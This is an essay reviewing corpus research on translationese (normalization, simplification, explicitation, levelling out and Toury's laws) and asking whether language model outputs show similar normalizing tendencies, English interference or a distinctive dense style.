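# Do language model outputs show the normalizing tendencies found in translated text?

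## What normalization means in translated text and in model outputs

Translations differ from texts written directly in the same language. Readers rarely notice the difference in a single sentence, but counts over many texts show it in translators' word choices, the length of their sentences, and how often they spell out connections that other writers would leave to the reader. Corpus linguists, who count features in large collections of text, have described several of these differences as a tendency towards more ordinary language, and they call one form of it normalization. People complain of something similar in language models, whose prose reads smoothly but often sounds the same. Testing whether models share translators' tendencies requires knowing what the linguists proposed and how they measured it.

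Translationese is the term for the statistical traces of translation. It goes back to Martin Gellerstam, who in 1986 compared novels written in Swedish with novels translated into Swedish from English. According to Volansky's *On the Features of Translationese* (2012), Gellerstam treated the differences as a statistical phenomenon rather than the result of bad translation. In the European Parliament proceedings that Volansky studied, the rate of commas helps distinguish translated from original English. English translated from ten other languages has about 50 commas per thousand tokens (words and punctuation marks), while original English has about 38.

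*“Translationese” (and “post-editese”?) no more* (Jiménez-Crespo, 2023) describes how translation scholars dropped the word “translationese” in the 2000s because it had come to suggest stilted writing and they feared it would harm translators' standing. Machine translation researchers kept using it in its neutral sense. Jiménez-Crespo's second objection, which is more relevant here, is that people generalized findings from one genre or language pair to all translation. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models by generalizing from one model and one kind of prompt to all model outputs.

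According to Volansky, even competent translators leave traces because every translation is a compromise between fidelity to the source text and fluency in the target language. William Frawley had made a stronger claim in 1984 with his idea of a "third code". He argued that a translator has to accommodate two codes, the source language and the target language, and that the result "emerges as a code in its own right" (quoted by Laviosa and Liu in *Translation Universals*), with its own standards derived from the other two.

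### Baker's universals and Toury's laws

In 1993 Mona Baker proposed that linguists look for universals of translation, features that typically occur in translated text, seldom occur in original text, and do not come from the influence of any particular source language. She first listed six candidates. By 1996 she had four, and later researchers usually test those four.

Explicitation is the tendency to spell things out. Volansky repeats a case from Baker in which an English author writes that the example of Truman was always present in his mind. The Arabic translator expands this into a fairly long paragraph that identifies Truman as the American President Harry Truman, who succeeded Franklin Roosevelt. Simplification is the tendency to use plainer language, with shorter sentences, fewer ambiguities, a narrower vocabulary, and a lower lexical density (the share of words that are nouns, verbs,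 adjectives or adverbs). Normalization is the tendency to conform to the typical patterns of the target language, or even exaggerate them. For example, a translator might complete a sentence the author left unfinished or tidy up eccentric punctuation.

The fourth tendency, levelling out, means that translated texts resemble one another more than original texts do. Unlike the other three, it cannot be found in a single text. Some linguists prefer the term convergence. Redelinghuys (2016), in *Levelling-out and register variation in the translations of experienced and inexperienced translators*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test it. Some measure how much a feature such as lexical density varies within a group of texts. Redelinghuys compared registers, which are varieties of language used in particular situations, such as news or academic prose, and asked whether translators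 pull them all towards a neutral middle.

The four tendencies overlap, and Pym, in *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, doubts that they are four separate things. Explicitation and simplification both make a text easier to read. They can also conflict, because spelling things out makes sentences longer, while simplification is supposed to shorten them. Pym also argues that if translations gravitate to the centre, they should avoid being extremely explicit or extremely simple, which undercuts the other universals. Richard Xiao and Guanrong Dai, as reported by Redelinghuys, reply that the tendencies need not be extreme. They hold relative to the source or to ordinary target-language writing, and a moderate shift in many texts is enough to bring those texts closer together. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Pym's objection that the tendencies overlap, and a researcher who finds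 shorter sentences still has to say which tendency they are evidence for.

Pym's larger criticism is that Baker left out interference from the source text. Gideon Toury, who had written of universals before Baker did, came to prefer the word "laws", partly because it allows for exceptions. He formulated two laws. Under the law of growing standardization, translators tend to replace the particular relations within a source text with more habitual options from the target language. Under the law of interference, features of the source text's make-up tend to pass into the translation. Baker's four universals all elaborate the first law, and her definition excludes the second.

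An invented French sentence shows how the laws can have opposite effects: *Son silence, il le portait comme un manteau trop grand.* Word for word, this is "His silence, he wore it like a coat too big." A translator who keeps that version shows interference, since few English writers would choose its French word order. Another translator standardizes the sentence to "He was uncomfortably quiet", which drops the image of the coat. The first version would score low on a measure of how usual its wording is in English and the second would score high, although both translate the same sentence. A third translator might write "He wore his silence like a coat that was too big for him", which standardizes the word order but keeps the French author's image. Pym describes a similar mixture among translators who use translation memories, programs that suggest stored renderings of earlier sentences. Their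 terminology becomes more uniform while their syntax stays closer to the source.

Toury expected both laws to vary in strength, with more standardization where translation has a marginal place in the receiving culture and more tolerance of interference where the source language has prestige. Pym suggests that both laws arise because translators avoid risk, which they are seldom rewarded for taking. A translator in doubt can choose what sounds normal, or can stay close to a source for which somebody else is responsible.

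### Two kinds of corpus

Baker's programme depended on the comparable corpus, which pairs a collection of translations with a collection of texts originally written in the same language, matched for subject, language variety, period and length. The alternative is a parallel corpus, which pairs each translation with its source text.

The choice between them limits what a researcher can prove. In a 2000 study, Maeve Olohan and Baker counted the optional "that" in sentences such as "She said that she would come", and found it more often in translated English than in original English. They read this as explicitation. But Pym notes that the equivalent word seems to be obligatory in most of the other languages he asked about, so the translators may have carried it over. A corpus that contains only English can show that translated English differs from original English, provided the two collections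 are very well matched, but it cannot show what causes the difference.

With a parallel corpus, one can see whether the translator added the word or the source already had a counterpart, but not whether the finished translation has more of these words than English writers normally use. Silvia Bernardini and Adriano Ferraresi therefore combined the designs in a 2011 study, which Laviosa and Liu summarize. They measured English loan words in translated and original Italian computing texts, then examined the English sources to see how the translators had made their choices. The translators used fewer loan words than the Italian authors did, which is normalization where one might have predicted interference.

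### Measuring diversity

Several of the claims above concern the variety of a text's vocabulary. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, give the example "I saw a man with a saw". It has seven tokens and five types, since "saw" and "a" each occur twice, so the ratio is 5/7, or 0.71. The verb "saw" and the noun "saw" count as one type here because they are spelled the same.

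The ratio takes no account of how evenly a writer uses the words. Entropy does. If *p* is the share of all tokens that belong to a given type, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the types. For the sentence about the saw, three types have a share of 1/7 and two have 2/7, which gives *H* ≈ 1.55. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, show how the two measures can part. Take texts of ten tokens in a language with only two words. Any text that contains both words has a ratio of 2/10. If each word occurs five times, the entropy is 0.69. If the split is two and eight it falls to 0.50, and with one and nine to 0.33. The writer has the same vocabulary in each case and leans more and more on half of it.

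Text length badly distorts the type-token ratio. As a text grows, its writer keeps reusing common words, and new ones appear at a falling rate. Heaps' law describes this as *V* = *αL*^*β*, where *V* is the number of types, *L* is the number of tokens, and *β* lies between 0 and 1. The ratio is therefore *αL*^(*β*−1), which shrinks as *L* grows. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found values of *β* from 0.53 to 0.61 in six collections of more than a billion words each. At *β* = 0.6, a text ten times as long has about four times as many types, so its ratio is about 40% of the shorter text's, even if the person writes the same way.

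The first US presidential debate of 2024 shows how much a modest difference in length can affect the type-token ratio. Labbé and colleagues counted 8,064 tokens and 1,184 types for Donald Trump, and 6,729 tokens and 1,193 types for Joe Biden. Trump's raw ratio was 0.147, 17% lower than Biden's 0.177. Labbé and colleagues estimate that at Biden's length Trump would have used 1,062 types, 11% fewer than Biden. Roughly a third of the apparent gap therefore came from Trump talking longer.

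Labbé and colleagues show that correcting for length by drawing words at random from the longer text overstates its vocabulary, by more than 10% at some points, because speakers use words in clusters. The names of countries, for example, come up together when the subject is foreign policy, and random drawing scatters them. A common alternative is to slide a window of fixed size along the text and average the ratio of distinct words to total words over all positions. Volansky cut the material into chunks of about 2,000 tokens for the same reason. Anyone who compares a chatbot's long answers with people's short ones needs some such correction, or the chatbot's vocabulary will appear poorer simply because its answers are longer.

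Entropy also changes with text length, so using it doesn't avoid the problem. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that the two measures follow each other closely in very large collections, so entropy adds little separate evidence there. They also found higher entropy in tweets than in books or web pages in the same language, because tweets have more slang, abbreviations and loose grammar. Comparisons therefore need to match register as carefully as length, and high entropy doesn't necessarily mean good writing.

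Neither measure can detect when two people make the same point in different words, so researchers use text embeddings for that. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. "The shop shuts at six" and "The store closes at 6 p.m." share only two words but should score high. The average score over all pairs in a set of answers indicates how alike the answers are in meaning. No particular score counts as "too similar", because scores depend on the embedding model and the prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, for example, human answers will be alike too. The useful baseline is therefore the similarity among human answers to the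 same prompt.

### From translators to language models

Machine translation is the closest link between translated text and model outputs. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three kinds of translation system on European Parliament proceedings. They had each system translate the source side of its own training data, then compared the output with the human text of the same content in the target language. In French, the human text had a type-token ratio of 3.02 per thousand, and the output of the most varied system had 2.07. The ratios are small because the collections are very large. The feminine *présidente* appeared 1,490 times in the human text and 617 times in that system's output. Vanmassenhove and colleagues attribute such losses to what they call algorithmic bias, in which a system exaggerates frequent patterns and loses rarer ones. The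 systems were small by present standards and built only to translate.

A chatbot is produced differently, through several stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This model can continue a document in almost any style, but it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train it further on example answers so that it learns to behave as an assistant. In preference training, people or other models then rate competing answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated higher. The model's outputs could become narrower at any of these stages, and each stage would suggest a different explanation.

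Comparing models with translators needs care because a model that writes freely has no source text. A prompt such as "write a story about a lighthouse" fixes very little of the wording or content, so one cannot check whether the model made an implicit link explicit or made an unusual image more conventional. There is also no source text to cause interference in Toury's sense, although habits from the training text, much of it in English and some of it translated, could produce something similar. When a model summarizes or rewrites a document, there is a source, and the closer comparison is possible again. For free writing, researchers can only use comparable corpora, which give weak evidence about what causes any differences.

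A corpus of translations usually contains the work of many translators, while a hundred answers from one model come from a single system and may well resemble one another more than the answers of a hundred people would. Whether it is fair to compare one model with many people depends on the purpose, but it probably is fair for someone worried about what millions of readers will see.

"Normalized" can mean four things when applied to a model's outputs. Suppose a hundred residents each answer whether their town should ban cars from its centre, and a model answers the same question a hundred times. Compared with the residents' answers, the model's might be simpler, with fewer different words and plainer sentences. They might be more typical, using common phrases from writing on transport where a resident would have mentioned the butcher's delivery van. They might be more alike, with each answer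 discussing air quality, then trade, then parking. Or they might be less committed, with more hedges (words such as "perhaps" that weaken a claim), fewer boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen one), and no conclusion about whether to ban cars.

These four senses need not go together. Academic prose, for example, is highly typical of its kind but far from simple. A model could produce a hundred ornate answers with a rich vocabulary that all make the same three points, and a type-token ratio computed on each answer separately would miss the repetition. It could also recommend the ban firmly every time, which would be fully committed but show no variety of opinion. The first three senses correspond fairly well to Baker's simplification, normalization and levelling out. The fourth has no counterpart on her list. The closest idea in translation studies is Pym's description of the cautious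 translator, for which there is some evidence. Laviosa and Liu cite a 2019 study in which Kruger traced the extra "that" in translated English largely to risk avoidance rather than to the source languages.

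## How strong the evidence on translations is

Sara Laviosa was among the first to test Baker's ideas on a large comparable corpus. Her work in the 1990s supported some of them and contradicted others, and later studies have also been mixed. The results depend heavily on what the researchers counted, the kind of text, and the language pair.

### Vocabulary in translated English

*Core Patterns of Lexical Use in a Comparable Corpus* (Laviosa, 1998) compared fourteen books of fiction and biography in English translation, about a million words, with samples from eighteen books written in English, about 730,000 words. The translations had a lower lexical density (the share of content words in a text), at 52.9% against 55.0% in the originals. They also relied more on common words. The 82 most frequent words in the translations, counting forms such as "go" and "went" as one word, made up 56.2%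 of the text, while the 87 most frequent in the originals made up 51.6%. Laviosa had already found the same patterns in articles from *The Guardian* and *The European*.

Sentence length did not match Laviosa's prediction. Translated newspaper articles had shorter sentences than original ones, but translated fiction had longer ones, averaging 24.1 words against 15.6. Two novels by José Saramago account for much of the gap, since their sentences average 44 and 53 words in English. Without those two and a book by Thomas Bernhard, translated fiction still averaged 18.6 words. The translated newspaper articles showed levelling out, resembling one another in lexical density more than the originals did, but the translated books did not.

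Two translators, Giovanni Pontiero and Lawrence Venuti, produced half of the fourteen books, and 89% of the translated words came from Romance languages. A difference of two percentage points in lexical density could therefore be partly due to Romance grammar or to these two translators' habits.

### Stock phrases and the optional "that"

Lexical density is a poor measure of how conventional a translator's wording is. Baker looked at recurring phrases instead in *A corpus-based view of similarity and difference in translation* (2004). *A Corpus-based Study of Translation Universals in Korean-English Literary Translation* (Chung, 2022) reports that Baker found translators into English used phrases such as "that is to say" and "in other words" far more often than authors writing in English, and that she thought the translators were trying to sound fluent. But people also use both phrases to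 explain what they have just written, so the same counts could be evidence of explicitation. Baker stressed that researchers need to be more open about how they choose features and interpret the results.

The differences for the optional "that" are much larger than Laviosa's. Olohan and Baker used two corpora of about 3.5 million words each, according to Viktor Becher's 2011 doctoral thesis. Translators included "that" after forms of "say" in 50.2% of the cases where it was optional, compared with 23.7% for authors writing in English. After "tell", the figures were 62.7% and 41.5%. In *Leave it out!*, Olohan found the same pattern with "promise" (68% against 34%). The corpora had by then grown to more than six million words each, and "in order to" occurred 1,225 times in the translations and 250 times in the originals.

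Olohan's counts of contractions suggest a different explanation. Going by her figures, writers of the original texts shortened "I am" to "I'm" about 80% of the time, and translators about 54% of the time. "I am" is more formal than "I'm" but no more explicit. Olohan notes that contractions and the omission of "that" tend to occur together in informal, conversational writing. So the translators may have written more formally, or the original novels may have contained more dialogue.

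Becher therefore prefers to explain the extra "that" by interference, as Pym also suggested, and by normalization, rather than by a subconscious urge to be explicit. The normalization here would be a preference for conservative, formal English.

In 2005 Dorothy Kenny tried to settle the matter with translations from German, where the equivalent, *dass*, is also optional. According to Becher, the translators included "that" after "say" in 42% of cases, and in 51% of those the German had no *dass*. Where they left "that" out, the German had *dass* 21% of the time. Kenny concluded that translators tend to add the word. Becher objects that she should have started from the German sentences, because the 51% and 21% are shares of different totals.

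Kenny's figures allow a rough version of that calculation. They imply that about 33% of the German sentences had *dass*. The translators dropped it from 37% of these and added "that" to 32% of the rest. As a result, 42% of the translated sentences had "that", which is above the German rate and well above the 24% that Olohan and Baker found in original English. If only German and English habits had influenced the translators, the figure should be between 24% and 33%. Something else probably raised it, and a preference for formal English would have that effect. However, the calculation combines two different corpora and leaves out German sentences that the translators rendered without "say".

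### What happens to unusual wording

The most direct way to test for normalization is to see how translators handle unusual language in the source. Kenny (2001), in *Lexis and creativity in translation*, did this with a two-million-word corpus of German literary texts and their English translations. She picked out words that occurred only once and seemed to have been invented by the author. Translators replaced about 44% of them with ordinary English. Laviosa and Liu report that the figure for unusual combinations of words was 16%.

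Normalization happened often, but in most cases the translators kept the wording unusual. Laviosa and Liu add that the outcome depended partly on how translators understood their job and on the two languages. German writers can freely build new compound words, and puns can rarely be kept in English translation. Some of the 44% therefore reflects what is possible in English rather than a preference for ordinary wording.

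Kenny (1998), in *Creatures of Habit?*, describes some earlier evidence. Ria Vanderauwera examined English translations of about fifty Dutch novels and found that the translators were reluctant to reproduce strange imagery. Kirsten Malmkjær compared several English translations of a single Danish text and found that most of the translators chose conventional wording where the author had broken the conventions of Danish. Malmkjær's result is especially useful because the shared source text rules out differences in subject matter as an explanation. Toury found that translators into Hebrew exaggerated a typical feature of the language, using fixed pairs of words (like "safe and sound" in English) even more than Hebrew authors did.

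### Tests that failed or split

The best-known negative result comes from Corpas Pastor, Mitkov and colleagues (2008), in *Translation universals: do they exist?* They compared three collections of Spanish translated from English (medical texts by professional translators, medical texts by students, and technical texts) with texts of the same kind originally written in Spanish. The professional medical translations and the technical ones had a less varied vocabulary than the texts written in Spanish, while the student translations showed no significant difference.

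The figures from Corpas Pastor and colleagues show longer sentences in the translations in all three comparisons, although the difference is statistically significant only for the technical texts (27.3 tokens against 18.1). One readability formula rated the technical translations five school grades harder than the originals. Their results for sentences need care, because they write in their discussion that the translated sentences were shorter and the texts apparently easier to read.

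The long sentences also affect the vocabulary result. Corpas Pastor and colleagues calculated type-token ratios over blocks of 6,000 sentences, so each block of technical translation had about 50% more tokens than a block of original text. With a Heaps exponent of 0.6, the extra length alone would lower the ratio by about 15%, and the reported difference was 20% (0.020 against 0.025). Most of the apparent simplification in the technical texts may come from dividing them by number of sentences. The gap in the professional medical texts, 0.027 against 0.042, is too large to explain this way.

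They found no support for convergence. To compare grammar, they counted every sequence of three parts of speech, such as article–adjective–noun, and measured how far apart the collections were. The professional medical and technical translations were 0.34 apart, and the matching originals only 0.15. The other two pairs of translated collections were also further apart than their originals. They mixed students' work with professionals' work, and fragments with whole documents, which could be part of the reason. Chung's review shows that the wider evidence on levelling out is also split, with two later studies finding it in literary texts.

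*Assessing lexical and syntactic simplification in translated English with entropy analysis* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 English texts translated from Chinese with 500 written in British English, covering news, general prose, academic writing and fiction. The researchers cut longer texts to 1,500 words, which keeps differences in length from distorting the comparison. The translations had the more varied vocabulary, with an average word entropy of 8.07 bits against 7.98. That difference is small, equivalent to having about 6% more words to choose from if all words were equally common. It was significant only in news and fiction, where the equivalent figures were about 13% and 15%.

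Wang and colleagues point out that all their translators were native speakers of Chinese working into English, which is common in China but unusual in this kind of research. Chinese names and institutions might also bring rarer words into the English texts, particularly the news. An earlier study, *Simplification in translated Chinese* (Liu, Liu and Lei, 2022), used the same measure in the opposite direction and found that translated Chinese had a *less* varied vocabulary than original Chinese. Neither study found simpler grammar in the translations.

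Guo (2025), in *Does simplification truly exist in translated Chinese?*, kept the target language and genre the same and varied the source language. Guo took 200 extracts of fiction translated into Chinese from each of six languages, and 200 extracts of original Chinese fiction. Each extract was about 5,000 characters long. Three of the fifteen features Guo measured show how the results differ:

| Source of the Chinese text | Vocabulary variety (type-token ratio per 1,000 words, %) | Lexical density | Variety of word combinations |
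|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.9 | 0.57 | 29.2 |
| French | 54.4 | 0.59 | 29.5 |
| German | 51.6 | 0.56 | 29.0 |
| Japanese | 52.7 | 0.61 | 27.3 |
| Russian | 51.8 | 0.58 | 26.0 |
| Spanish | 52.2 | 0.58 | 28.2 |
| Original Chinese | 49.6 | 0.62 | 29.6 |

The translators used a more varied vocabulary than Chinese novelists did, except when they worked from English, where the two were level. They also used a smaller share of content words and, in most cases, a narrower range of word combinations. Translation therefore appears to make Chinese more complex by type-token ratio but simpler by lexical density. Clauses were also longer than in original Chinese when the source was a European language and shorter when it was Japanese. Much of the earlier work on translated Chinese used only English sources, so it could not have revealed these differences between source languages.

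### Which features give a translation away

Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) also tested how well a computer program could recognize translations. They gave it one type of feature at a time and had it sort English texts into translations and originals. Guessing would be right half the time. The program was right 72% of the time using the type-token ratio, 65% using average sentence length, 96% using function words (grammatical words such as "of", "the" and "which"), and up to 98% using sequences of parts of speech. Some of the features that scholars had proposed as universal did no better than chance.

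The comparison puts simplification at a slight disadvantage, because a type-token ratio gives the program one number and a list of function words gives it hundreds. Even so, translations in this corpus typically differ only modestly from originals in word variety and sentence length, but very clearly in grammar. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who found no grammatical difference. Their measure considers how evenly a text uses the different parts of speech and ignores their order, which the source language is likely to affect.

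A program can recognize translations whether their grammar is more typical of English than usual or less, so high accuracy doesn't show in which direction translations differ. Volansky treats sequences of parts of speech, which reflect word order, as signs of interference from the source language. Accuracy also drops sharply when a program is tested on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on, which would be surprising if all translators left the same traces.

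Finnish provides clearer evidence about direction. Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit found that translators into Finnish used the particles *-kin* and *-han* less than Finnish authors did, as Laviosa and Liu describe. These particles attach to the ends of words and have no direct equivalent in most other languages. Anna Mauranen found the same for *toisaalta*, which means roughly "on the other hand". Nothing in the source text prompts a translator to use such expressions, so they come to mind less often. If translators instead exaggerated whatever is typical of the target language, they should overuse the expressions that only that language has.

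These results suggest that normalization and interference affect different parts of a text. Translators often replace an author's strange word or image with an ordinary one, while the grammar around it keeps traces of the source language. The evidence for the kind of exaggeration Toury saw in Hebrew is weaker. Richard Xiao and Guanrong Dai examined a range of features of translated Chinese and found explicitation and some simplification, but no normalization.

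### The dispute over universals

Given results like these, some linguists think the search for universals was a mistake. Juliane House argues that no such universals can exist, for reasons that Laviosa and Liu set out. Translation is a use of language, she argues, so whatever is universal in language will also show up in translation. She also argues that every translation involves a particular pair of languages, and that collecting many pairs does not produce a general law. A tendency found in one direction of translation may be missing in the other, as the two entropy studies of Chinese and English later showed. House notes that genre matters too, since German translators of popular science make things more explicit than German translators of economic texts do. The prestige of the source language can also affect how people write in the target language, even when they are not translating.

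The first of these points is the weakest, because Baker was asking what distinguishes translated text from other text. The others are strong objections to a claim about *all* translation, but they do not rule out a tendency that holds in many languages and genres but not all.

Becher criticizes the usual explanation of explicitation more than the counts behind it. The usual claim is that translating itself makes texts more explicit, beyond any differences between the languages. Becher argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect this. He compares the claim to a wartime finding that bombers hit their targets more often when more enemy fighters attacked them. Clouds explained the pattern, because on cloudy days the fighters stayed away and the bomber crews couldn't see their targets. Similarly, a difference between translations and originals might be real but have a cause other than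 translating itself.

Becher illustrates this with a study by Linn Øverås of novels translated between English and Norwegian. In one example, the English translator changed "a Hobby" to "a Hobby cigarette" because English readers wouldn't know the brand. Yet Øverås found that additions of this kind outnumbered omissions in both directions, by 347 to 149 into Norwegian and by 248 to 76 into English. If differences between the two languages were the only cause, one might expect additions in one direction to be matched by omissions in the other. Becher calls the result remarkable and accepts that it needs explaining. In his own study of English and German business texts, he concluded that grammar and the needs of readers could account for each case.

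Andrew Chesterman defends the research but gives up most of what the word "universal" implies. He sees it as an ordinary search for patterns, in which researchers test a broad hypothesis and narrow it when they find exceptions. He also separates claims about how translations differ from their sources from claims about how they differ from other texts in the same language, since evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In 2020, Gert De Sutter and Marie-Aude Lefer went further and called for a new research agenda that treats translation as one of several influences on a text, alongside factors such as genre and source language. Many recent studies take this approach, which seems better because it lets researchers estimate how much of a difference remains after accounting for the other influences.

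### Why translators normalize

Scholars have proposed several causes, which could operate together. Pym proposed risk avoidance, which Haidee Kruger's 2019 study of the word "that" supports. Besides counting the word, Kruger looked at which verb came before it, what kind of subject the sentence had, and how far the verb was from the clause that followed.

Sandra Halverson's explanation is based on memory rather than caution. Related words and meanings form networks in the mind, and the most central ones are the easiest to recall. A translator looking for an English verb for a slow, aimless walk will probably think of "walk" before "amble" or "saunter". Halverson calls this gravitational pull. It would explain Laviosa's finding that translators rely more on common words, but it fits less well with the richer vocabularies that Guo and Wang and colleagues found.

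Editors and publishers also influence the final text. Kenny gives the example of a Lesley Glaister novel in which a man gives someone "a brief three-cornered glance". The German translator, Hans-Christian Oeser, invented an equally strange word, *Dreiecksblick*, literally "triangle glance". His editor wanted something more normal, like a furtive look from the corner of the eye. Kenny searched a fifty-million-word English corpus and found "sidelong" and "furtive" glances but no "three-cornered" ones, which supported Oeser's view that the original was unusual. Oeser's word was kept. If the editor had replaced it, a researcher would have counted the result as normalization by the translator. Kenny suspects that market pressure causes such editing, particularly in countries like the United States, where translations made up only about 3% of the books published at the time.

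The remaining explanation is the effort of using two languages at once. People writing in a second language make a similar effort, and researchers have found that their English, like translated English, tends to be more formal and explicit than that of native speakers. This suggests that some features of translated text are features of bilingual writing in general. But Qianxi Lv and Junying Liang found that consecutive interpreters, who wait for the speaker to pause, simplified more than simultaneous interpreters, who listen and speak at the same time. They had expected the opposite. The results for the Spanish students also count against this explanation, since inexperienced translators presumably find the work harder, yet theirs were the texts without a simpler vocabulary. Professional habits and editing may matter more than effort, although one set of student texts is weak evidence.

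The safest assumption for a comparison with language models is that translators in certain genres and language pairs tend towards ordinary wording, though only on some measures. The most consistent findings are a lower share of content words, although Guo found no significant difference for Japanese, and, in English, more formal grammar. It is not safe to assume that translations have shorter sentences or are more similar to one another. A model that used a richer vocabulary than human writers could still resemble a translator, because the translators of Chinese news and fiction did so too. If a model's output also favoured ordinary wording, the cause would still be an open question, since a wish to please editors or protect a career could not explain it.

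## Four answers about language models

Researchers fall into four groups on whether language models share translators' tendencies. One group holds that models favour common, safe wording much as translators do. Another finds traces of English in what models write in other languages, which would make the resemblance a case of interference. A third describes model prose as a distinct style, denser and more formal than ordinary writing. The last doubts that anyone has shown model outputs to be unusually alike, because the studies lack a proper comparison with people. The groups seldom address one another's arguments or evidence, so some of their predictions have to be inferred from their positions.

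### Safe choices

The case for normalization comes mainly from Eva Vanmassenhove. Her paper *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) extends to chatbots the argument that she and her colleagues made about machine translation. Every language has a few very common words and constructions and a long "tail" of rare ones, and she argues that models trained to predict the next word tend to prune the tail.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that when novelists describe a slow walk, 40% write "walked" and 12% each write "strolled", "ambled", "wandered", "trudged" and "sauntered". A system that always picks the most probable word will write "walked" every time, and the words that 60% of the novelists chose will disappear. A system that picks words at random in those same proportions would keep the novelists' mixture, so the argument holds only if something makes the system favour the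 most common word.

Vanmassenhove suggests several possible causes. Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps only the few most probable versions of a sentence at each step, and so favours what she calls "safe" constructions. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training may strengthen this tendency in chatbots. Developers also train new models on web text partly written by older models, and each round can remove more of the rare patterns in the language, a process known as model collapse.

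Language models resemble human translators more clearly in their output than in the causes behind it. In the French part of the earlier study, the thousand most common words made up about 80% of the human text and 82% to 83% of the systems' output, which resembles Laviosa's finding that translators lean on common words. Among the possible causes, Halverson's idea that central words come to mind first is fairly close to a model choosing the most probable word. Pym's risk avoidance has a looser parallel in preference training, which will discourage odd phrasing if the people who rate a model's answers mark it down. Vanmassenhove doesn't make these comparisons with Halverson and Pym, which are inferences from reading her work alongside theirs.

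She anticipates the objection that chatbots often have a large vocabulary. A model has learned from millions of writers, so one of its answers may well be more varied than one person's. She expects the loss of variety to appear across many answers, because people bring their own habits and dialects to a subject while a model keeps returning to the same choices. A rich vocabulary in single answers is therefore not evidence against her view.

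Vanmassenhove applies the same reasoning to opinions. People are biased in many ways, and some question their own biases, whereas a model passes on the dominant biases in its training data. She makes no prediction about hedging, and the argument from safe choices doesn't give a clear one. The frequent word is usually also the safe one, but people state most things without hedging. A model that followed frequency would therefore hedge no more than people do, while one that had learned to avoid complaints would hedge more.

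Vanmassenhove expects the greatest losses in languages with little text on the web and in those with many word endings, where each form is rarer. The French feminine plural *présidentes* occurred eight times in the human text of the earlier study but never in the output of two of the three systems. She accepts that engineers might call such losses efficient standardization, but that wouldn't excuse a missing plural, since a system without it can't always write correct French.

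### An English accent

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, compare multilingual models to English speakers learning another language. (This is not the Guo who studied translated Chinese.) These learners carry English habits into the new language, and a model might do the same because most of its training text is in English. Only about 8% of the training text for Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 models was in other languages.

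English could influence a model's German or French in two ways. The model may process a German prompt in a form close to English and then, in effect, translate its answer. Or it may have learned German partly from texts that people and machines had translated from English, and picked up the translators' habits. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, consider both explanations and say their results can't separate them. If training text is the cause, models should show fewer traces of translation in languages into which people have translated little from English. The first explanation doesn't predict that difference.

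The evidence about training is more direct when models translate. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the unnatural wording in models' translations to the example translations used in supervised fine-tuning. They leave open how much comes from other training stages, and their finding may not apply to free writing.

The French for "make a decision" shows how interference would differ from normalization. French speakers "take" a decision (*prendre une décision*). A model that normalized would use that phrase almost every time, even where French writers might choose a livelier verb such as *trancher*. A model with interference from English might occasionally write *faire une décision*, copying the English word for word. Valentini and colleagues suggest that preference training has taught models to avoid oddities that people notice, so such obvious mistakes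 should be rare. Interference would then appear mainly in frequencies, with the model overusing constructions that French shares with English and underusing those it doesn't. Translators into Finnish likewise underuse particles that have no counterpart in the source language.

The traces should also point to English in particular. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that simple programs can tell which language a text was translated from. If a model's German resembled translations from French as much as translations from English, the traces would need another explanation.

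None of these researchers denies that models normalize. The sharp contrast between interference and normalization comes from Toury's two laws, and Vanmassenhove expects English sentence structure to "bleed through" into other languages. Guo and colleagues also accept that model-written English differs from human English, and an English accent can't explain that difference. They don't discuss hedging or opinions. One might infer that a model would carry English-speaking attitudes and polite formulas into other languages, and Vanmassenhove cites research in which stereotypes found in English did spread this way.

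### A style of its own

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3 to continue human texts of many kinds, from academic articles to film scripts. They concluded that assistant models write in a dense style full of nouns, even when continuing informal speech. In this style, a sentence such as "They decided to close the school, and parents were angry" could become "The closure decision provoked parental anger."

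The second sentence uses only ordinary words and would suit a council report, but it would be strange in a text message. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, Reinhart says that people adjust their writing to the situation, while models "write a certain way". On this view, models depart from the norm mostly by failing to follow the conventions of each kind of text.

Other studies found the same general trend. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and much less argument from personal experience. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) describe "attractors", styles towards which most models drift, including a drift from conversational towards informational prose. They also acknowledge that each model has its own stylistic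 features. Rudnicka (2025) argues in Scientific American that models develop individual styles and don't just average their training data.

In the most recent version of this view, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) argue that the newer models they studied, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, compress their sentences in ways that make reading harder. A model may write "calendar it" for "put it in your calendar", or leave out the optional "that" in "the house that the contractors built". Translators into English tend to include the optional "that" after "say", although this is a different construction. To get a standard of ordinary wording, Clark and colleagues machine-translate a model's text into Japanese and back, which normalizes it. They treat the features that disappear as the model's own choices.

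This goes further than the claim by Reinhart and colleagues. Prose full of abstract nouns is conventional in an official report, but "calendar it" is unusual in any kind of text. Both descriptions may be accurate, since they concern models about two years apart.

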